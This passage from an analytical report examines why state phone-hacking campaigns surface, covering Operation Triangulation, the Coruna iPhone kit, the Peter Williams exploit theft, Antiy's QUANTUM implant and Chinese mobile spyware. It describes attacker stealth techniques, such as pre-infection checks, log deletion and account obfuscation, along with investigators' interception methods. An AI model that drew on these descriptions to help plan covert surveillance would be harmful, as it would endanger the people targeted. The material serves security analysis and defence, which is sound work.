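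Russian companies have moved closer to the state since then. Uren (2025) describes how three of them, including Kaspersky, have developed stronger ties to it since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. CNA (2025), the think tank whose research Uren discusses, adds that some Russian security companies directly support the government's hacking operations. This makes Russian companies less likely to expose Russian spying, but no less likely to expose American spying. Maschmeyer and Smeets note in *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media* that Chinese companies have also begun to name foreign attackers publicly.

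Large collections of public reports reflect all these choices. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model and other tools to extract information from 1,509 reports published between 2014 and 2023. It attributes 232 cases to China, 229 to Russia and 125 to Iran. Its data contain 62 Chinese campaigns against the United States and two US campaigns against China, and it concludes that China carried out 31 times as many attacks.

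That conclusion goes too far. A ratio of 31 to one implies only two published American campaigns against China, so a few undisclosed operations would change it drastically. The researchers acknowledge possible selection bias but consider their collection reasonably representative. It also isn't limited to Western reports, since Kaspersky is one of its largest sources. China may well attack the United States more often than the United States attacks China, but the ratio can't show by how much. *Identifying Authorship Style in Malicious Binaries* (2021) found a similar bias towards non-Western state groups in its malware samples, which came from public reports.

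One detail in the decade-long study suggests that some campaigns go unreported because they are well hidden, not only because those who find them don't publish. Project Sauron was the longest of the 235 campaigns whose duration the researchers could estimate. A suspected US group ran it for almost five years against targets in Russia, Iran, Rwanda and Italy. This is only one case, but it shows that a capable agency can hide a large operation for a long time, even in countries whose security companies would gladly expose it.

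Rivalry between companies probably reveals less about operations on phones than on computers. Antivirus software on a computer can inspect far more than an app on an iPhone can, so companies in Russia and China have much less evidence to work with. Still, Kaspersky and the Chinese company Antiy have both published findings on suspected American phone operations, so such operations can become public even when Western companies publish nothing about them.

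### The operation that Google shut down

The best-documented example of silence about an ally's phone hacking comes from Google. In January 2021, its Project Zero published a detailed series of posts about a hacking group that had used 11 software flaws against iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers. Blechová's *Google shutting down an active counterterrorism operation (2020)* dates the first attacks to February 2020 and a second wave to October. Infected websites sent visitors' browsers to two servers that held the exploits, so this web-delivered campaign doesn't belong in the table of zero-click attacks.

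In March 2021, MIT Technology Review's *Google's top security teams unilaterally shut down a counterterrorism operation* reported that the hackers worked for a Western government allied with the United States, and that Google had ended their live counterterrorism operation. Google's posts had named neither the government nor the targets, although its security teams knew both. According to Pixel Envy's *When Google Burned a U.S.-Allied Counterterrorism Operation*, neither has become public since.

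The decision caused an argument inside Google. Critics such as the security researcher Michael Coppola object that Google destroyed a government's counterterrorism capability on its own authority. American officials made a similar complaint in 2018, when Kaspersky exposed a US operation against members of ISIS and al-Qaeda. They said the exposure deprived the operatives of a valuable surveillance programme and put soldiers' lives at risk. On this view, a company cannot judge the harm of blocking an exploit if it can't see the intelligence the exploit produces.

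Google's defenders reply that the flaw is in everyone's phone, no matter who is exploiting it. On the technology news site LWN, corbet (2021) quotes MIT Technology Review's account of Google's reasoning that other attackers will eventually use the same flaws, so fixing them is always the right choice. Pixel Envy cites WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware outbreak that spread using an exploit stolen from the NSA. The Coruna kit, which spread from spies to criminals, is a more recent example.

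The case for fixing the flaws seems stronger. Google can't leave terrorists' phones vulnerable while protecting everybody else's, and it can't be sure that only one government knows about a flaw. Fixing the flaws did hurt the ally, but any government that relies on a zero-day already risks someone finding and fixing it.

Naming the government behind an attack is a separate decision from fixing the flaw, because a fix protects users even if they never learn who attacked them. Romanosky (2017), in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Attacks*, argues that public attribution by companies can open up debate about what states should be allowed to do, and can help governments discuss an attack with each other by citing a company's findings without appearing aggressive themselves. But companies don't bear the diplomatic consequences, and a mistaken or premature accusation can push a government into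 reacting. Robert Lee, a former NSA official who runs the security company Dragos, told CyberScoop that where an attack comes from should not decide whether a company publishes. He said a company may choose not to expose operations against extremists, but it should have a public policy and apply it consistently.

Google's approach fixed the flaws and made the technical details public without naming the operator. If Google, Apple or WhatsApp handled a zero-click attack by an allied agency the same way, outsiders would see only another attack by an unknown group. Google's review of 2025 left 48 of 90 zero-days without a public attribution, and outsiders can't tell how many of those, if any, Google could have attributed to a friendly government.

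## What brought suspected Five Eyes phone operations to light?

Outsiders have documented only one zero-click campaign that may be the work of a Five Eyes agency, Operation Triangulation. They discovered it because the attackers infected phones at a company whose business is detecting spyware. Most other evidence about these agencies' phone tools comes from insiders who leaked or sold them, or from groups that later obtained the tools and used them less carefully.

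| Case | What became public | How it came to light | Time before publication | Evidence of who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Triangulation | Zero-click attack through iMessage | Kaspersky noticed odd traffic from its staff's iPhones | About four years | Russian accusation without technical evidence, plus a later code comparison |
| Coruna | Web-delivered iPhone kit | Google and iVerify caught later users | Unknown | Probably American-made, original operator unknown |
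| Williams theft | At least eight exploit components, not named | Criminal case | About three and a half years | Guilty plea |
| "Quantum" attacks | iPhone implant | Antiy captured a sample and matched it to leaked NSA files | At least nine years | Fairly strong for the NSA |
| Snowden and Vault 7 leaks | Internal documents about phone tools | Insiders | Varies | Very strong for the tools, weak for the targets |

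### Strange traffic on the office Wi-Fi

At the beginning of 2023, Kaspersky's monitoring software flagged several iPhones belonging to staff at its Moscow headquarters. The phones were on the company's Wi-Fi network for mobile devices. According to Kaspersky's *How to catch a wild triangle*, each phone contacted Apple's iMessage servers, downloaded what looked like a small attachment, exchanged data with an unfamiliar server for less than a minute, and then began a longer session with another server. Restarting the phone stopped this activity. The traffic was encrypted, so the analysts could see only its destination and volume.

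The phones were physically accessible, but the forensic tools of the time could not copy the full contents of recent models, so the analysts worked from backups. They assumed the attackers could listen through the microphones and read staff messages. To avoid alerting the attackers, the analysts met in person, with their phones in airplane mode and sometimes in bags that block radio signals.

Kaspersky's researchers began with the iMessage attachment folders, where Citizen Lab had found FORCEDENTRY in 2021, but found neither an exploit nor any malware. They made progress only when they combined the phone backups with the network logs, which gave the exact times of the suspicious connections. The backups showed that a system program Apple had retired years earlier had used data at around those times. Kaspersky could then check any other backup for the same trace. In its first report, Kaspersky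 (2023) dated the oldest traces to 2019 and said the attack was still going on in June 2023.

Without the network logs, a lab that received one of these phones would not have known which minutes of a four-year timeline to examine.

### Catching the exploit

Kaspersky now knew which phones were infected, but it had neither the exploit nor the implant. The implant did not survive a restart, so the operators kept reinfecting the phones, and each new infection gave the analysts another chance to capture part of the attack:

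1. They logged several colleagues' iMessage accounts in to a spare Mac that recorded incoming messages. The attackers infected a phone again, but the Mac recorded nothing, and Kaspersky never found out why.
2. They routed previously infected phones through a server that could decrypt some of the traffic. This captured a script that inspected the phone, but the script encrypted everything that came after it.
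3. They altered the script on its way to the phone so that it used an encryption key they had chosen. The next infection gave them two exploits and a clue to the attachment's file type.
4. They changed a few bytes of the attachment as a phone downloaded it. The exploit could not run and delete the evidence, so the key that unlocked the attachment stayed on the phone, where a backup could capture it.
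5. They used similar methods to obtain the implant and the extra modules it loaded.

The investigation took more than six months and uncovered four zero-days, which Kaspersky reported to Apple. Few other victims could have done this, because Kaspersky had many infected phones in one building, its own traffic records, and malware analysts on staff. It also had to let the attackers reinfect its own employees, which most employers would refuse.

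### A careful operator

The operators of Triangulation took far more care to avoid detection than most vendors' customers seem to. Kaspersky's *The outstanding stealth of Operation Triangulation* describes two separate checks that ran on each phone before the implant was installed. Both sent details of the phone to the attackers' server so that the operators could avoid infecting a security researcher's test device and exposing their exploits. The second check also deleted crash logs and traces of the malicious message. The operators then used the implant to collect and delete any remaining logs that might give them away. They could also set the microphone to stop recording when the owner turned on the screen.

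These checks failed because Kaspersky was using real employees' phones, which had years of ordinary activity on them, and the researchers were watching the phones from outside. The operators kept infecting them even after Kaspersky had installed settings that let it intercept the phones' traffic.

As a precaution, the operators sent their messages from about 40 Apple accounts, whereas a single account linked the two journalists attacked with Graphite. This partly backfired because the component that erased traces of the messages needed a list of the accounts to search for. It carried all 40 in scrambled form, and Kaspersky captured the component and unscrambled most of the list.

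Some of the implant's modules include code for versions of iOS older than 8.0, which few people still used after 2015. This suggests that the developers had been working on parts of the toolkit for several years before the earliest infection Kaspersky found.

Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), of Kaspersky, also called the exploit chain the most sophisticated they had ever seen. iPhone chips have hardware that should protect the most sensitive parts of memory even when an attacker controls the rest of the system. The attackers bypassed this protection by writing data to parts of the chip that Apple's own software does not use. Each write had to include a code calculated with a secret table. Larin and colleagues think Apple's engineers or its factory may have used the feature for testing, but they could not explain how the attackers learned about it.

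Triangulation is therefore strong evidence that careful operators can get caught too. Their riskiest decision was to attack Kaspersky, which had already found sophisticated spies in its own network in 2015, so they should have expected it to look for them. They may have decided that getting into a company that exposes American operations was worth the risk, and they did have access for about four years.

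### Russia's accusation

Kaspersky published its first findings on June 1, 2023. The same day, Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) accused American intelligence of hacking several thousand iPhones. Axios' *Russia accuses U.S. of hacking thousands of iPhones* (2023) reports that the FSB also accused Apple of cooperating closely with the NSA. The FSB said the victims included Russian subscribers and diplomats in Russia from NATO countries, Israel, Syria and China.

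The NSA declined to comment. Apple said it had never worked with any government to put a backdoor into its products and never would. That denial does not cover the possibility that American intelligence hacked the phones without Apple's help. The FSB published no evidence that Apple knew about the attacks. The use of an undocumented chip feature does not prove that Apple cooperated, because an attacker could have learned about the feature in other ways. Larin and colleagues suggest, for instance, that Apple may once have revealed it by mistake in a software release.

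SecurityWeek's *Russia Blames US Intelligence for iOS Zero-Click Attacks* notes that the FSB released no technical details. The Record's *Russia accuses US of hacking thousands of Apple devices* (2023) reports that Kaspersky could not at first confirm a connection between the FSB's announcement and its own, then pointed to a statement by Russia's computer security agency that the technical traces in both cases were the same. Ivan Kwiatkowski, a senior Kaspersky researcher, also judged that the two were related.

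It is unclear whether the FSB discovered the campaign independently. The FSB said it had noticed anomalies in iPhones while securing Russia's telecoms networks (China Daily, 2023). Kaspersky's Igor Kuznetsov told Reuters that his company had found the attack on its own and had not shared its findings with Russia's computer emergency team until the day of publication, according to Prothom Alo's *US hacked thousands of Apple phones in spy plot* (2023). If both accounts are true, two organisations detected the campaign separately, and a government that monitors its own phone networks can catch an agency's zero-click attacks. But the FSB may have known about Kaspersky's investigation before the company shared its findings, which would also explain the timing of the FSB's statement.

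Kaspersky has never said who was behind Triangulation. When Reuters asked about American involvement, Kuznetsov replied, "It's very hard to attribute anything to anyone." BGR's *Most Sophisticated iPhone Attack Ever Used A Hidden Hardware Feature* quotes Larin as later saying that the campaign did not match any known group's pattern. Western trackers have added little. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Russian iPhone users* (2023) lists the United States as the suspected sponsor, but the attribution it records came from the Russian security services.

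The FSB's figure of several thousand phones is also unverified, but a large campaign is plausible because the attackers infected dozens of Kaspersky's employees and the company was fairly confident that it was not the main target. If the true number was 3,000 and nobody else had noticed the campaign, the simplest estimate of the risk of exposure per target is one in 3,000, or about 0.03%. That is roughly half the equally uncertain estimate from WhatsApp's 2019 case. If these estimates are right, the operators' extra care reduced the risk per phone, but attacking thousands of people still carried a substantial risk of exposure.

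### How Coruna reached careless users

Until 2026, the case against the United States depended mainly on the FSB's claims. New evidence came from Coruna, the web-delivered iPhone kit that spread from spies to criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group collected more of the kit as its users became less selective about their targets.

| When in 2025 | User | Who received the exploits | What Google recovered |
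|---|---|---|---|
| February | Surveillance vendor's customer | A few chosen targets | Parts of one exploit chain |
| Summer | Suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users from one area who visited hacked Ukrainian sites | Three browser exploits |
| End of the year | Criminals operating from China | iPhone users anywhere who visited fake finance sites | All five chains |

The criminals also put a test version of the kit online by mistake, with the developers' internal names still in it. Google learned from these names that the kit was probably called Coruna. The developers' extensive comments were in what Google judged to be native English, while the cryptocurrency-stealing software that the criminals attached wrote its log messages in Chinese.

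The Coruna kit could attack iPhones running any version from iOS 13 to iOS 17.2.1, which came out in December 2023. Google first saw it in use more than a year later, after Apple had fixed the browser flaw it relied on. This copy of the kit therefore probably left its developers around the beginning of 2024, although they may have kept a newer version. Nobody has published evidence of how its original owner used it. If an American or allied agency attacked people with it, those operations are still hidden, even though outsiders now have the tool.

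### Did the same people write both tools?

Two of Coruna's exploits use flaws that the Triangulation attackers had used as zero-days. Google noted this in its March 3, 2026 report but did not claim that the two tools had the same author. Kaspersky was also cautious, because the details of both flaws had long been public and other researchers had written their own exploits for them. But some of the servers Google listed were still delivering Coruna, so Kaspersky downloaded all of its components and compared the code.

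Kaspersky's *Coruna: the framework used in Operation Triangulation* (2026) focuses on the five exploits that attack the kernel, the core of the phone's operating system. One is an updated version of a kernel exploit from Triangulation. The other four are built on the same framework and share code with it. The developers wrote two of those four after Kaspersky exposed the campaign.

The updated exploit's version checks support this conclusion. The exploit relies on a flaw that Apple fixed in a test version of iOS 16.5, yet it also checks for iOS 17.2 and for processors released in autumn 2023, on which the flaw no longer existed. Kaspersky believes the developers used shared code for all five exploits, so when they added support for newer phones to the newer exploits, the same checks ended up in the old one. Someone rebuilding the exploit from public descriptions would have had little reason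 to include them.

In a statement on March 26, Kaspersky (2026) said it was confident that the same author created the kernel exploits in both tools. It is harder to rule out that someone else obtained the original source code and kept developing it, but Kaspersky attributes the updates to the original developers. The company still has not named them or said who operated either tool. Several agencies can use the same contractor's exploit, so even a certain match between the tools would not show that one agency ran both.

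### Did an American contractor write Coruna?

iVerify's *Coruna Exploit* (2026) judges that a nation-state almost certainly built the kit, "very likely the United States", and that someone then leaked or stole it and resold it. The summary box in the same document drops the hedge and says the United States built it. The hedged version fits the published evidence better. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) likewise treated the American origin as a possibility.

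iVerify's judgement rests partly on the code's resemblance to earlier tools linked to the US government. The kit's English comments point the same way, but only weakly, since native English speakers work for companies in many countries.

Stronger evidence comes from two former employees of the defence company L3Harris, who told TechCrunch that its hacking division, Trenchant, had developed Coruna "at least in part" (Schneier, 2026, *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*). Both knew the company's iPhone tools, but they spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check their account. Schneier treats it as establishing an American origin, though he still uses "possible" in his title. Google has not endorsed either claim. It suggests in its report that there is a market for second-hand exploits but does not say who wrote these.

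### What Peter Williams stole

Peter Williams's theft of exploit components from Trenchant is much better established. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) reports that he worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 until the mid-2010s and later became Trenchant's general manager. SecurityWeek's *Ex-US Defense Contractor Executive Jailed for Selling Exploits to Russia* dates the thefts from April 2022 to June 2025. He pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*.

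The buyer was Operation Zero, a Russian broker that says it resells exploits to customers outside NATO, including the Russian government. Prosecutors said Williams sold the components for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and the court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million. Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026) reports that he admitted causing his employer an estimated $35 million in losses.

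Trenchant's internal controls did not stop Williams quickly. When the company began to suspect a leak, it put him in charge of the investigation, and he fired one of its researchers. The researcher, who worked on iPhone exploits, later told TechCrunch that he was a scapegoat. He said he had no access to the Chrome exploits that the company suspected him of leaking.

The Justice Department has not said which exploits Williams stole, so nobody has proved that Coruna was among them. Several facts make it plausible:

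- The former employees say Trenchant wrote at least part of Coruna.
- The copy of Coruna that Google found probably left its developers during the years when Williams was stealing.
- The US Treasury says Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, as MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports.
- A suspected Russian group was using Coruna by summer 2025.

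Each of these also fits other explanations. Many leaks could have happened in a three-year window. The Treasury did not name the unauthorised user, and the first user Google saw was a surveillance vendor's customer rather than a Russian agency. Coruna contains 23 exploits, while prosecutors counted at least eight components, and outsiders do not know whether one component could contain several exploits. Schneier writes that a Trenchant employee seems to have sold Coruna to the Russian government, but the court case established only that Williams sold unnamed components to a broker.

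Knowing who wrote Coruna would also help identify who ran Triangulation, because the two tools share a kernel exploit. If Trenchant wrote that exploit and meant it only for the US government and select allies, as it did the components Williams stole, one of those governments probably ran Triangulation. Williams's thefts began about three years after the campaign's oldest infections, so they cannot explain its early attacks.

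That argument requires that the same developers wrote both exploits, that they worked for Trenchant, and that the operator was one of Trenchant's intended customers. If each step were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold would be about 51%. An American or allied operator is more likely than 51% because the target was a Russian security company and because of the FSB's accusation, though the accusation may be unreliable. It is also the only evidence for the NSA in particular, and another American agency or an ally could have run the campaign.

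### Antiy's old sample

The Chinese security company Antiy says that in 2014 it captured an iPhone implant belonging to the Equation Group, the security industry's name for hackers widely identified with the NSA. Antiy published its findings only after the Russian company Kaspersky exposed Triangulation in 2023. Antiy's *Airborne Delivery and Covert Penetration*, based on a 2025 conference talk, compares the two cases.

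The older attack was delivered through the web. According to Antiy, the attackers had broken into routers and other equipment at telecoms companies around the world. A system called QUANTUM monitored the internet traffic passing through this equipment. When it detected a target, it inserted malicious data into the person's web traffic and exploited a flaw in Safari. Intellexa's Mars system later used a similar method.

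The small implant collected basic information such as the phone's internet address, username and language. It could also receive further files, but Antiy never obtained any. Antiy estimates that the operation began in about 2012.

Antiy first connected the implant to the Equation Group because it resembled tools the group had used on other operating systems. Leaks gave Antiy stronger evidence. The implant's settings contained an identifier that also appears in one of the NSA hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers, an unidentified group, published in 2016 and 2017. The implant also behaved like VALIDATOR, which checks a target before the operators install a larger implant and is described in the NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked.

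A shared identifier in two pieces of code is good evidence if Antiy reports it accurately. Antiy hides some of the implant's settings, including its server addresses, and does not explain where it found the sample. Its report is openly political, and the company has been arguing with American critics who say that Chinese companies depend on foreign research and leaks. Antiy points out that it published its first two reports on the Equation Group in 2015, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. That is a fair reply in general, but the most convincing part of this attribution comes from leaked files.

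Antiy's attribution of Triangulation is much weaker. Antiy treats the campaign as American because both tools check a target before sending the main implant, use separate modules, encrypt their traffic and have server names made of random words. Many skilled attackers would make the same choices. Antiy also says it cannot tell whether its sample is an early version of the Triangulation implant.

### Documents from inside the agencies

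Leaked documents can reveal an agency's phone tool that no researcher has caught. In December 2013, the German magazine Der Spiegel published an internal NSA catalogue that included DROPOUTJEEP, an iPhone implant. The catalogue dated from 2008, when the NSA still needed to get close to a phone to install the implant but planned to develop a remote method. It was published during the Snowden disclosures, but it is not certain that Snowden was the source.

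In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of internal CIA files. They listed exploits for iPhones and Android phones, some of which the CIA had obtained from the NSA, its British counterpart GCHQ or private suppliers. A US court later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of leaking the files, which leaves little doubt that they were genuine.

These documents are the clearest proof that American agencies have built or bought tools for hacking phones. They contain much less about whom the agencies targeted or how often they used the tools, so they cannot show whether agencies attack fewer phones than vendors' customers do. They are also old, and Apple and Google have since rebuilt much of their phones' security. A tool that required physical access in 2008 reveals little about what the NSA can do remotely in 2026.

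### Why these cases surfaced and others may not have

Triangulation came to light because one of its targets, Kaspersky, was unusually capable of detecting it. Kaspersky's accounts of the discovery do not mention any warning from Apple. Civil-society labs, which found most of the vendor cases, did not find this campaign, but Kaspersky used their Mobile Verification Toolkit to examine its backups.

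A large company that controls a platform can also catch Western agencies. In 2021, Google disclosed a Western counterterrorism operation it had caught, without naming the government responsible. Governments may also find intrusions in their own networks, and China has accused the NSA of hacking its national time service.

Insiders are harder for an agency to defend against because technical stealth does not protect against them. Uren argues that the NSA guards its exploits more carefully than the FBI, which often needs them for short investigations and may have to explain its methods in court. This gives the NSA good reason not to share its exploits. Agencies that do not share exploits still need them, so governments turn to contractors such as Trenchant. That spreads knowledge of the exploits across more organisations, any of which may employ someone willing to sell it.

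One disclosure can also help researchers understand another case or prompt another company to publish. Kaspersky could recognise Triangulation's code in Coruna only because it had captured the earlier exploit in 2023. Before that comparison, Triangulation had not been linked to any other known tool. Antiy kept its sample private for nine years until Kaspersky's report prompted it to publish, and other companies may have findings that they have never connected or released.

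Exposing these campaigns has taken years. Triangulation ran for about four years before it was exposed, and about 11 years passed between the estimated start of the Quantum attacks on iPhones and Antiy's report. Even if investigators exposed every agency campaign after four years, those that began in 2023 or later would still be hidden in December 2026. The true average delay is probably longer, because it can be measured only for campaigns that have already been found.

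## Why are so few zero-click attacks traced to the Chinese and Israeli states?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a zero-click phone attack with a tool that the Chinese or Israeli state built for itself, probably for different reasons. Researchers regularly catch Chinese state-linked phone spyware, but it nearly always arrives through malicious apps, links or websites, and China has other ways to learn what people say on their phones. Israel licenses the companies whose products account for most publicly documented zero-click attacks, so investigators may already have found Israeli state operations and attributed them to a vendor.

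### How Chinese phone spyware reaches its targets

*Unmasking State-Sponsored Mobile Surveillance Malware from Russia, China, and North Korea*, a conference talk by Schmittle, Islamoglu and Balaam of the security company Lookout, names more than 20 Chinese phone-surveillance tools disclosed between 2013 and 2024. It describes three ways these tools get onto phones, none of them zero-click: police or border officials confiscate the phone and install the spyware by hand, the target downloads it from a fake app store or forum, or someone sends the target a persuasive message.

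The usual targets are people the Chinese Communist Party sees as a threat to its rule: Uyghurs, Tibetans, followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement, Taiwanese, and democracy advocates from Hong Kong. The table lists the best-documented tools and campaigns.

| Spyware or campaign | How it reached phones | Who investigators link it to |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Uyghurs and Tibetans, 2019 | Links in messages and hacked websites | A group Citizen Lab calls Poison Carp |
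| MOONSHINE | Apps shared through Telegram and WhatsApp | Poison Carp |
| BADBAZAAR | Apps that hide spyware | APT15, a Chinese state-backed group |
| LightSpy | Hong Kong news sites, in 2020 | APT41, and a software company in Shenzhen |
| EagleMsgSpy | Someone holding the phone | A Chinese software company, with police help |

The 2019 attacks were the most sophisticated, but even they were delivered through the web. According to Citizen Lab's *Weaponized Words* (2025), they were the first documented use of iPhone exploits against these communities, and Citizen Lab, Google's Project Zero and the security company Volexity discovered them separately.

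Methods cheaper than zero-click attacks often work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes MOONSHINE as Android spyware that poses as a legitimate app. CyberScoop reports that MOONSHINE requests only permissions the app would plausibly need, so the requests don't look suspicious. Lookout found four Android spying tools hidden in apps for Uyghurs, such as Uyghur-language keyboards, that worked as advertised while spying on the user.

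A 2025 attack on the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organisation, used the same trick on Windows computers, hiding malware in a Uyghur text editor whose real developer the targets knew and trusted. Citizen Lab found the malware unremarkable but the delivery extremely well tailored to the targets. An attacker who can do this has little reason to risk an exploit chain worth millions of euros to spy on an exile.

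However, this record is biased toward malicious apps, whose samples Lookout's researchers study and which are easy to collect because attackers have to distribute copies. An implant that arrives through iMessage and disappears at the next restart leaves no comparable sample. Most of the known victims also belong to exile and minority groups, and the units that watch them may not be the ones that spy on foreign ministers.

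### China's contractors make vendors' mistakes

Private companies do some of this work for the Chinese state. CERT-FR says many contractors supply the army, the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security, and that some, such as I-Soon, may run the hacking operations themselves. In April 2025, six governments jointly warned about software deployed by a contractor in Chengdu with reported ties to the Ministry of Public Security, according to MCAC's *Western intelligence agencies warn spyware threat targeting Taiwan, Tibetan rights advocates*.

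These contractors get caught in much the same way as Western vendors. For example, *China-Linked Surveillance Platform Spans at Least 117 Servers, Targets Routers* (Ticong, 2026) describes how two researchers at the security company Arctic Wolf investigated LightSpy. They started with one known server in Beijing, searched for others with matching certificates, and mapped at least 117. Citizen Lab had exposed Paragon's servers by a similar method. SC Media adds that a LightSpy operator had placed a personal order through the control panel, giving his real name and office address, which led the researchers to a Chinese contractor.

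The control panel also had demonstration accounts, billing controls and settings for different customers. The researchers concluded that LightSpy was a product with several users. Arctic Wolf had earlier linked the attacker behind LightSpy to APT41 with high confidence, but APT41 may be only one of those users.

Documents from I-Soon leaked in February 2024. Citizen Lab says they tied servers from its earlier research on attacks against Tibetans and Uyghurs to commercial firms that the Chinese government had hired.

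Chinese state-linked operations are not especially well hidden, at least when contractors run them against exiles. If those contractors had used zero-click exploits widely, researchers would probably have detected some of the attacks by now. This reasoning doesn't apply to a small, separate unit with its own exploits and servers.

### Access without hacking the phone

A government that wants to listen to someone's calls can hack the phone company instead of the phone. In December 2024, US authorities warned that Chinese hackers had done this on a large scale, in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. Fortune (2025) quotes Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of the House Intelligence Committee, as saying that the hackers could listen to calls in real time and read text messages. Chinese hackers also tried to access phones used by Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 election campaign. China denies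 the allegations.

The campaign went well beyond the United States. The FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint warning from several governments, says the hackers focused on the large routers that carry telecoms companies' traffic, and also broke into transport, hotel, government and military networks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, says the stolen data can let Chinese intelligence track its targets' communications and movements around the world.

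An intruder at the phone company used by Ana, the trade negotiator, could hear her ordinary calls, read her text messages and see roughly where she was. Records stolen from a hotel chain could reveal her travel plans. A forensic lab would find no trace of this on her phone, because nobody had hacked it. But the intruder could not read her encrypted WhatsApp messages, open her files or switch on her microphone in a meeting. Doing so would require hacking the phone itself, or another device or account that holds the same data.

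Breaking into an online account is often easier than breaking into a phone. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) describes hackers who impersonated a former White House official in July 2026 and invited AI experts to join an invented policy committee. Those who replied received a link to a fake login page for Microsoft's file-storage service. A stolen password can give hackers access to documents that are also on the target's phone, at almost no cost.

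An operator can also take control of a router and redirect the traffic of every phone and computer that uses it, without infecting those devices. Arctic Wolf's researchers confirmed LightSpy infections on two routers, in South Africa and the Czech Republic.

The Chinese state has little need for exploits inside China, because police can confiscate a phone and install spyware such as EagleMsgSpy. CERT-FR also says that since 2019 party members have had to install an app, Xuexi Qiangguo, that collects personal data including their location. Other governments have to hack phones to watch their domestic critics, which is how many of NSO's customers were publicly identified. China can watch most of its critics at home by other means, so it avoids one of the most common ways of getting caught.

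CERT-FR says that zero-click research is difficult and that some states prefer simpler methods that the user also can't detect, such as access to the victim's network. This is a plausible explanation for China, but it's incomplete, because network intrusions like Salt Typhoon's don't collect the same things as phone hacking.

### A suspected attack through iMessage

The closest thing to a public Chinese zero-click case is unconfirmed. In late 2024 and early 2025, iVerify noticed very rare crashes in the process that handles iMessage on iPhones belonging to people in politics, the media, government and AI companies in the United States and European Union. iVerify (2025) traced them to a flaw in the feature that updates a contact's nickname and picture. It thinks an attacker could trigger the flaw by sending many updates in quick succession, corrupting the phone's memory as one step in a longer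 exploit chain.

iVerify believed that someone had targeted six phones. Four had the distinctive crashes, and two had what it called clear signs of successful exploitation. On one phone, many iMessage attachments appeared and disappeared within seconds of a crash, which might be an attacker cleaning up. A senior EU official whose phone had crashed in this way also received a threat notification from Apple.

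All six people had some connection to China. Some were confirmed targets of Salt Typhoon, others had campaigned against the Chinese Communist Party, and others had business interests of particular concern to the party. iVerify said this could point to China but that it did not have enough evidence to say who was responsible.

Apple strongly denies that anyone used the flaw maliciously, Orr (2025) reports in *iMessage flaw may have allowed for zero-click targeted attacks*. Apple fixed the flaw in early 2025.

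iVerify's evidence is suggestive, but it has several weak points:

- Nobody has published the exploit or an implant, and iVerify itself wrote that its findings did not definitively prove exploitation.
- Rare crashes can have innocent causes. iVerify looked at data from 50,000 iPhones, so it had many chances to find an odd pattern.
- The connection to China is loose. Many senior officials, campaign staff and executives have done something that interests Beijing.
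- The notification shows that Apple thought someone had attacked the official, but the attacker may have used a different flaw.

The evidence is also consistent with a commercial spyware vendor. iVerify's technical report says the crashes resembled attacks "typically associated with commercial spyware operations". The case is not in the earlier table of zero-click attacks because the table requires more than an unexplained crash.

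If iVerify is right, however, the case weakens the idea that China hacks phone companies instead of phones. China would have targeted some of these people in both ways, perhaps because Salt Typhoon could not read their encrypted messages through the phone companies.

### What would distinguish the explanations for China?

China may have zero-click tools and use them widely without getting caught. It may have little need for them because its other means of access are good enough. Or it may have them and save them for a handful of targets.

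China has the talent to develop zero-click attacks. Uren notes that the Matrix Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, offered $2.75 million in prizes in 2024, more than double what its best-known international rival, Pwn2Own, paid out that year. CERT-FR reports that at another Chinese contest, in 2021, a team called Pangu ran its own code on an iPhone 13 Pro after a single click. A zero-click attack needs a different entry point but can use much of the same exploit chain after that. In Google's count, Chinese state groups also use more zero-days than those of any other state, though mostly against network equipment. It would be surprising if a state with these resources had no zero-click exploit.

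Wide use is harder to believe than limited use, which is much easier to hide. If each target carried a 0.1% chance of exposure, a single campaign against 1,400 people would have about a 75% chance of becoming public. With ten campaigns of 20 targets each, the chance that even one became public would be only 18%. American companies also have no reason to keep quiet about a Chinese campaign. The 0.1% risk is a guess, but the gap between the two results is large enough that it would remain even if the guess were fairly bad.

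Better evidence could come from several sources, such as a leaked contractor's manual or price list offering a zero-click system, which would show that the tools exist. The I-Soon leak is the closest example so far, but it's a poor guide to the best-equipped units, which may not use such companies.

Forensic checks on many senior officials' phones would help most. An unfamiliar implant on the phones of only a few of the most important people would suggest a state that uses its exploits sparingly, while infections far down the ranks would suggest wide use. Finding no infections would favour the view that China relies on other kinds of access, provided the checks could detect an implant nobody had seen before, which is a big assumption.

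Officials' move from ordinary calls and texts to encrypted apps offers another test, because it makes access to phone companies less valuable. If China has been relying on that access, it should turn increasingly to hacking phones, computers and accounts. A cluster of confirmed phone attacks on people whom Salt Typhoon had already targeted would fit that prediction well.

The most likely explanation for now is that contractors use cheap methods against exiles, hackers collect calls and travel records in bulk from networks, and the states save any zero-click exploits for the few people those methods can't reach.

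### How Israel's spyware companies are tied to the state

The classification problem is different for Israel. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, a study of 49 spyware vendors and the companies and people connected to them, finds that the industry is concentrated in Israel, Italy and India. The Israeli companies have two documented ties to their government.

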